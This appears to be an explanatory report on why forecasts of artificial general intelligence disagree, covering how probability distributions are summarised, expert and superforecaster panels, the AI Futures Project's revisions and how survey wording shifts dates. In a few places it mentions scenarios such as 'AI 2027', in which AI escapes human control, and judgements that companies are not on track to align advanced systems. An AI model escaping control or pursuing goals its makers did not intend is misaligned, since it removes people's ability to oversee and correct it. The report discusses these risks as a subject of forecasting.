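# Why forecasts of AGI disagree, and how talk of AI failure shapes expectations

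## What an AGI forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasters differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify. Officials, investors and the companies building AI still make plans that depend on when it arrives. Researchers have used surveys, forecasting panels and mathematical models to estimate the date.

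Published estimates of when AGI will arrive run from 2027 to past the middle of the century. This range is odd because most forecasters know the field well and are looking at the same systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers. It reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. It finds that differing definitions explain some of the gap, but by no means all of it.

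Much of the remaining disagreement is about AI itself. But a single year is a poor summary of what most forecasters believe, and some people who argue over dates would assign nearly the same probability of AGI to each year.

### A spread of dates

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone. Properly stated, it divides 100 percentage points of probability among the coming years, keeping some back if AI might never get there. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI comes before the 10% date, and a 10% chance that it comes after the 90% date or not at all.

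Take an invented forecaster, writing at the end of 2026, who divides the points like this:

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 9% | 44% |
| 2031 | 7% | 51% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 67% |
| 2036–2040 | 12% | 79% |
| 2041–2050 | 11% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028, but the forecaster gives only a 24% chance that AGI will exist by the end of that year. The cumulative probability reaches 10% at the end of 2027, passes 50% late in 2031 (the median), and reaches 90% at the end of 2050. The distribution is right-skewed, with probability concentrated in the early years and a long tail after them, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late.

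Three newspapers could accurately report one person's forecast, made on a single day, under the headlines "AGI most likely to arrive in 2028", "Expert gives even odds of AGI by 2031" and "AGI may not come until after 2050".

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI escapes human control. In January 2026, after the group released a new model, several newspapers reported that its members had pushed their dates back. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared an old mode, 2027, with a new median. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and by January 2026 it was the end of 2030. So his forecast had slipped by about two and a half years, but a reader who compared 2027 with the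 end of 2030 would have thought it had slipped by more than three.

Kokotajlo's full distribution from earlier in 2026 looked much like the invented one. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who writes on catastrophic risks, discusses it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The forecast was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, the median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. (Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.) Ord imagines explaining this graph to a smart policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has no idea when such AI will arrive. He admits that this conclusion undersells the graph, but thinks it a much better summary than "four years", which nearly everyone would hear as "between three and five".

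Ord also suspects that much of the dispute between "short" and "long" timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. In the table above, AGI has almost a one-in-four chance of arriving within two years, but it is also more likely than not to take longer than four. Someone worried about being caught unprepared will emphasize the first figure, while someone asked for a best guess will give the second. This doesn't explain every dispute, since a forecaster with a median of 2029 and one with a median of 2060 disagree however wide their distributions are.

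A forecast of this kind also moves by itself as time passes. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and nothing else has happened to change the invented forecaster's mind. The 24 points on 2027 and 2028 are gone, the other 76 scale up to 100, and the median moves from 2031 to 2034. To an outsider this would look like a retreat. Yet the forecaster had given a 76% chance to exactly what happened. (In practice two years of news would shift the numbers as well, in one direction or the other.)

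The short LessWrong forum post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* explains that any probability on AGI never arriving makes the ordinary average infinite or undefined, since "never" has no date. This limits the average's usefulness here. One can instead average over only the cases in which AGI arrives. If 4 of the last 10 points in the table stand for "never" and the other 6 fall around 2070, this average is 2035, four years after the median. The post's guess is that people who say "I have a two-year timeline" mostly mean the median, and the well-known surveys and forecasting sites tend to define their figures that way.

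Some published medians are conditional, meaning that they hold only under a stated condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question in two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Then they gave the year in which they would expect this if it happened at all. If a panelist answers 70% and then gives 2045 as the median year, their chance of AGI by 2045 is half of 70%, or 35%, so their unconditional median is some way after 2045. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are also conditional, and a forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely would give a later date without that assumption.

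### Where the numbers come from

Nobody is an expert on when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says there are only different groups of experts with different weaknesses.

Expert surveys ask large numbers of published AI researchers about future milestones. These researchers understand the technology, but building systems is a different skill from judging where the field is heading. Superforecaster panels consist of people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel asks superforecasters, AI experts and members of the public the same questions so that it can compare the groups.

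Anyone can submit a prediction on a forecasting platform. The "community prediction" on Metaculus is based on the median of its users' forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily, according to the site's *FAQ*. Other platforms run markets in which people trade on the answer.

Quantitative models start from something measurable, such as the computing power used to train AI, and calculate when AI would cross some threshold. An influential model that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 compares the computing power available for AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. A model's builder may disagree with its output. Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Project's model, said in January 2026 that his median for the automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything was a year and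 a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model left out some ways AI would speed up progress.

Company leaders also make forecasts. They see new systems before anyone outside does, and they raise money on the strength of what they expect. They tend to give likelihoods in words rather than numbers. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Those phrases imply a probability distribution, but a listener has to guess whether "almost certainly" means 90% or 99%.

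In a group forecast, "median" can refer both to the date by which a member thinks AGI is 50% likely and to the middle of those dates across the group. "The median expert expects AGI by 2040" would typically mean that half the respondents put their own 50% date at 2040 or earlier. It would not show how uncertain each respondent was or how much the respondents disagreed.

### Arrival, danger, story and advice

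A forecast of AGI's arrival is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Whether it will go badly is a separate question, which the Forecasting Research Institute put to a panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The panelists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, which the institute defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress, so the institute evidently expected speed to matter. But the date when someone expects AGI isn't enough on its own to work out their risk estimate.

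Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that his median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of scientific progress. That is late compared with forecasts that such systems will arrive within a year or two. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and argues that even a 1% chance of extinction comes to roughly 80 million expected deaths, which is 1% of some eight billion people. That figure does not depend on when the danger arrives. The enthusiasts Ord calls "AI boosters" can expect a transformed world as early as the most worried forecasters do, but think it will be safe and welcome.

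A failure scenario is a concrete account of how AI development could end in serious harm, such as loss of control. Being concrete requires one date and one chain of events, so the details are almost sure to be wrong. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, co-author Lifland said the team had to choose particular goals for its fictional AIs, and he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Even a story made of much likelier steps is improbable as a whole. Five steps that are each 60% likely, given the ones before, have about an 8% chance of all happening.

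The date in such a story may not be its authors' median forecast. Showing that one of its details is improbable does little to weaken the broader claim that AI could end in disaster, because that claim would also be true if any of many other stories happened. A critic would have to show that most of those stories share the same flaw.

Some scenarios are meant for planning rather than prediction. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six highly uncertain factors in different ways to describe five contrasting futures for policymakers to plan against. Sarma and colleagues would like governments to use AGI forecasts similarly, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

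A recommendation concerns what people should do, but it can look exactly like a forecast. *AI 2040* is a long, dated narrative like *AI 2027*, from the same team at the AI Futures Project, but they introduce it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so 2040 is not the team's forecast. The team had said the reverse about *AI 2027*. In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, they deny attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events do not happen.

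Forecasters often make these different claims together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also judge that companies are not on track to align such a system, or give it the goals its makers intend. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

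The date depends on how fast AI research is moving, and the warning depends on the state of safety work. The call for a pause depends on both, as well as on the drawbacks of a pause and whether countries would comply. So a reader might accept the date and still oppose a pause, because they trust the safety work or doubt that rival countries would stop. Another might think 2027 is far too early and still want development halted. The forecast also assumes there will be no pause, so if one happened, the lack of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

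## Published estimates and how they have moved

The most recent AGI forecasts give some of the earliest dates. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (better than top human experts at virtually all tasks) would arrive before 2028. The same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

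*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by December 2025 people at OpenAI and Anthropic, the most bullish companies, were giving dates like 2027 and 2028.

Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic and co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that advanced AI is several decades away, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* But 80,000 Hours says many sceptics now concede that AGI could arrive within 20 years.

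The table gives the newest estimate from each kind of source, ordered roughly from earliest to latest. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Metaculus has an easier and a harder AGI question, and the date for the easier one comes from *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) on Futures of Intelligence, a personal website. The milestones vary in difficulty, so a gap of a few years between two rows may not reflect disagreement.

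| Forecaster and sample | Milestone | Estimate | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, six authors | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| People at OpenAI and Anthropic | AGI, loosely defined | 2027 or 2028 | By December 2025 | AI Futures Project |
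| Sentinel, a forecasting group | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | Reported November 2026 | Croxton |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | February 2028 | Early 2026 | Futures of Intelligence |
| Metaculus users, nearly 2,000 responses | "General AI", a four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | February 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | 50% by 2038 | 2026 | Wiblin |
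| Published AI researchers, thousands | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | 2023 | 80,000 Hours |
| LEAP superforecasters, about 60 | AI that outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if so | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, about 340 | The same | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
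| Ege Erdil | Advanced AI | Several decades away | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| LEAP public group, about 1,400 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 50% by 2037 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts every month. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute weights their answers to match the US population.

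The eighth wave of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, experts put the median year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

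Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by the 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Reporting that experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050 would therefore put the date about seven years too early. These figures are approximate because they treat the group's medians as if one person had given them all.

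The question also asks panelists to predict the verdict of the other panelists, which isn't quite the same as predicting AGI. Similar wording led the institute to misreport the answers to another question. It revised its first report and the forum post *Introducing LEAP* after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the error.

The institute's published highlights don't include the public's forecast for AGI, but they compare all three groups on a narrower milestone from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

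Panelists also forecast the longest such time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result passed the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

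The institute asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040 too, but its highlights leave out the answers.

The institute repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, about how much AI will matter by 2040, to see how opinion had moved since 2025. Panelists spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10.

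Over nine months, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level, which means they expected much less of AI than before.

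The share of experts who chose level 8 as the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026.

On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the median expert's answers imply. An average and a median can differ for many reasons, but some experts may also think that AI could matter as much as agriculture before it meets LEAP's definition of AGI.

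The public expects slower change than the other groups and is less optimistic about its effects. Only 42% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

### Movement since 2020

In 2020 the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus was 50 years away, or around 2070. By early 2025 it had moved up to about 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. 80,000 Hours found that by February 2026 both dates had become two years later, 2033 for the median and 2029 for the 25% chance.

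Part of that slip reflects another year without AGI, but some forecasters also saw less progress in 2025 than they had expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains one such change. At the start of 2025, the author saw a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, but later that year lowered it to 15%. The chance by the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%.

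One reason for the cut was that such an early date seemed to require AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. That would require the time horizon to double every 96 days on average, about twice as fast as the longer-term trend. The author thought this only about 25% likely.

Other groups also moved their AGI forecasts to earlier dates between 2020 and 2023. The median date in the large survey of published AI researchers was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful superforecasters with a strong interest in AI, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 28%, a considerably earlier forecast than it had made the year before.

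Superforecasters without that special interest expected AGI much later. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a group of 33 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The 2026 LEAP answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people using different definitions, but the change is in the same direction as on Metaculus.

One person's forecasts can change quickly, as Daniel Kokotajlo's did between 2018 and 2020. The AI Futures Project reconstructed them from his old statements. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, from which the group infers a median of about 2070. By early 2020 he gave a 40% chance to a similar milestone, or a median of about 2050. In November 2020 he wrote that he had "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030".

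His date had moved about 20 years earlier in less than a year, though the two dates were for slightly different milestones. After that it hardly moved, from 2029 in August 2021 to 2028 in April 2025.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Since *AI 2027* came out, the AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later once and earlier three times. For most of this period it published dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November 2026 it focused on the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone.

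| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 dates were later than the group's previous ones. When *AI 2027* appeared, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder coding milestone was 2030. The AI Futures Project had built a new model that assumed AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding.

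By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizons, including results for new models such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every four months, and Lifland every 4.5.

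Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an automated coder because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He had thought such a coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year. His revision was therefore based partly on measurements and partly on his impression of a model.

In August the group added two ways of estimating the date, one based on extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on extrapolating the leading company's revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that all three methods gave similar dates. They moved their forecasts only slightly earlier but felt somewhat more confident in them.

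From August 2026, all the group's forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, according to the AI Futures Project. The group's earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some members had left such delays out. Earlier medians are therefore harder to compare with later ones, because a member who had been allowing for delays would now give an earlier date without having learned anything new about AI.

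The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues said the biggest single influence on their new dates was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

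This change is larger than the table shows. Lifland had expected an automated coder in January 2030, and he now expects the harder milestone about two to three years before that. Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The December 2025 and November 2026 revisions both depended on how much AI speeds up AI research, and they moved the dates in opposite directions. The group's forecasts are therefore unusually sensitive to a quantity that is hard to measure. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

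### Disagreement within groups and between them

Three colleagues share a model and most of their evidence, but their August forecasts are far apart. These are their dates for an automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

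The three largely agreed on how soon an automated coder could arrive, with 10% dates that fall within five months of each other. They disagreed about how long it might take if something went wrong, and their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart.

Much of this comes from how much each of them trusted the model. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods agreed, and made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's figure of 70% by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

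Tetlock and Karger found that about half the variance in the pooled probability distribution of LEAP's experts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and about half from disagreement between experts. The first part is the average variance of the individual distributions, and the second is the variance of their means.

So even if the experts agreed on a central estimate, half the variance would remain. The standard deviation, which measures the spread in the original units, would shrink by only about 30%.

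LEAP's experts differ more from one another about when to expect AGI than the typical expert differs from the typical superforecaster. The two groups' median dates are three years apart, while the experts' middle 50% spans 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project give at least a 35% chance that AI will meet a higher bar, beating top experts and not just strong professionals, more than a decade earlier. LEAP's limit on cost and its requirement that most panelists agree might explain a few years of this gap, but they can't explain all of it. Neither can the idea that the two groups are describing different parts of one distribution.

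Not everyone who forecasts a late date for AGI expects AI to do badly on tests. Epoch AI points out that Lifland, whose median was then around 2031, and Erdil differ crucially over what benchmark scores mean. Someone could expect the same rapid gains in scores as Lifland and still put AGI decades away because they think the tests capture little of what human-level AI would require.

### Estimates that may be stale

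Of the estimates in the first table, only those from the AI Futures Project and Sentinel clearly reflect the advances of late 2026. The LEAP answers date from the spring and the Metaculus figures from the winter before. The companies and Erdil gave their forecasts in 2025. The researcher survey is from 2023, so its respondents had seen none of the models that led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates.

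Such forecasts can date quickly. In a 2025 LEAP forecast, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that 60% comes to about 4% a year. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

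The older estimates probably put AGI too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that nearly every group except company leaders had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. But other forecasters would not necessarily now agree with the AI Futures Project, whose members already expected AGI much sooner than most. The gap between their November dates and LEAP's spring dates therefore reflects both new evidence and an earlier disagreement. LEAP's experts had raised their average rating of AI's impact by only a fifth of a level in nine months, so a new wave of the survey could move their AGI date several years earlier and still leave it in the 2040s.

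## How definitions and question wording change the date

Two people with identical views about the future of AI can still publish different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Forecasters apply the term, or one close to it, to at least half a dozen milestones. Survey wording also matters, since researchers have given dates decades apart in answer to questions that seem to mean the same thing.

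### The main milestones

The table lists five milestones, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI |
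| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |

The first three definitions come from the AI Futures Project and the last two from surveys of AI researchers. Top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the best people, while HLMI only has to beat human workers, but HLMI must also be cheaper than they are and able to do physical work such as wiring a house. Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI as able to automate all white-collar work, so slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI by years without changing their date for top-expert-dominating AI.

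The definitions of the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher both depend on a choice that no company is likely to face, so people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached these milestones some time after it has.

A definition can also change between a survey and a summary of it. LEAP's 2026 question required AI only to beat a 90th-percentile professional. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's own write-up describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Someone who read only the footnote would think the experts had forecast the date of a harder milestone.

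Metaculus avoids some of this by naming particular tests. Its easier question, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), score 90% on puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, match a 75th-percentile student on the maths section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, score highly across a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, and solve interview-level programming problems with 90% accuracy.

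In both questions, the date depends on whichever part takes longest. A forecaster could expect AI to pass every written test this year and still give a late date because building the model car could take much longer. None of the tests measures whether the system could do a job, so AI might pass all of them well before HLMI, or do most office work before it can build the car.

### What AI can do and what it changes

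Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, three targets that forecasters often treat as one. AI may be able to do an accountant's work years before most firms use it for that, and firms may use it for years before the economy looks very different. HLMI and full automation of labour are both about capability, because the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". LEAP's definition also requires the system to be on the market. The Technological Richter Scale, which LEAP also uses, measures effects on society.

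Sarma and colleagues themselves confuse capability with adoption when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's instructions exclude deployment. If respondents had been estimating when full automation would be adopted, their very late answers would be much less surprising.

Two forecasters who both define AGI by capability may still require different levels of it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by 2030 AI will be able to do half of all paid tasks better and more cheaply than people, and that the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't will then double every two years, reaching 2 to 1 in 2032 and 4 to 1 in 2034. That forecaster would date AGI to 2030 if the definition requires half of all paid tasks, 2032 if it requires two-thirds, and 2034 if it requires four-fifths.

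| AGI means AI that can do | Ratio needed | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Most paid tasks | Just over 1 to 1 | 2030 |
| 90% of paid tasks | 9 to 1 | 2036 |
| 99% of paid tasks | 99 to 1 | 2043 |

If AGI has to do literally every task, this forecaster never expects it, because each doubling leaves some tasks over.

Real survey answers show the same pattern. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for. Respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to do 90% of them in 25 years, and 99% in 50 years. Raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast wait, moving the date from 2043 to 2068.

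### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey forecasts come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The researchers paid participants $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about AI risk would have less influence on who took part.

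The researchers compared samples of respondents and non-respondents and found some differences, such as a lower response rate among people in industry, but no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Enthusiasts or campaigners are therefore unlikely to have driven the results, but most of the dates came from people who had not studied the question closely.

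Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the year the middle respondent would have named. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

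The combined forecast from 1,714 usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the combined forecast from 774 answers was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, a far larger shift than for HLMI.

These results are now three years old. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, she wrote in a methods FAQ for AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, that the new results were "coming soon", but the group had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

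### The 69-year gap

The respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than HLMI. If an occupation is made up of tasks, however, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. It could come a little earlier, since some tasks are not part of anyone's job.

Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two questions at random, so greater scepticism in one group can't explain the gap. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three surveys they report, so the 2023 result was not a fluke. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put full automation 122 years away. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists.

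*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum post by a former AI Impacts employee, considers possible explanations for the gap between forecasts of the two milestones. Only the question about high level machine intelligence (HLMI) told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so those asked about full automation may have allowed for wars or disasters. But a disruption would have to be extremely long to explain a gap of most of a lifetime, and according to the post, few respondents were probably thinking about one.

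Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy where nobody works. Or they may have taken "task" to mean only short, well-specified work, or only mental work. Doing every such task would be much easier than doing a job, with its vague responsibilities and physical demands.

The preceding questions could have encouraged this. The HLMI group first considered four items from a list that included folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The other group considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Respondents dated the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than any task on the list. If each group treated its examples as typical, that could explain why the second group gave later dates.

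The post's best guess is that the gap is related to what people imagine a task to be, which seems the most plausible explanation. This could be checked without a new survey by seeing whether people who happened to get harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

A 2019 survey also suggests that respondents do not attend closely to the exact threshold. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the survey asked about machines able to do "every or almost every task" that people can do now. This is a lower bar than HLMI, which requires machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than people. The lower bar should have produced an earlier date, but the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 and 2060 that Grace and colleagues obtained for HLMI in 2016 and 2022. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by decades, although it should have made little difference.

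This makes it hard to say when AI researchers expect AGI. Most reports of the survey quote only 2047. Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions and got 2073, but a date between two readings of a question may not represent anyone's view. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own field had come towards human-level performance during their time in it. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years, or 2042. That is much closer to the HLMI date than to 2116, but human-level performance in most fields of AI wouldn't necessarily mean human-level performance at everything.

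### A year or a probability

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. They asked half the respondents how many years it would be until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

A person with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast whether asked to name years or probabilities. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, its chance of arriving within 20 years must be at least 50%. But forecasts from people who named years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while forecasts from people who named probabilities reached it only after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

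The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Perhaps people hesitate to give a high probability to something so dramatic by a stated date, but are willing to name a fairly early year when asked when it will have a 50% chance of happening. Whatever the cause, two polls of the same researchers could report dates 17 years apart because of the wording alone.

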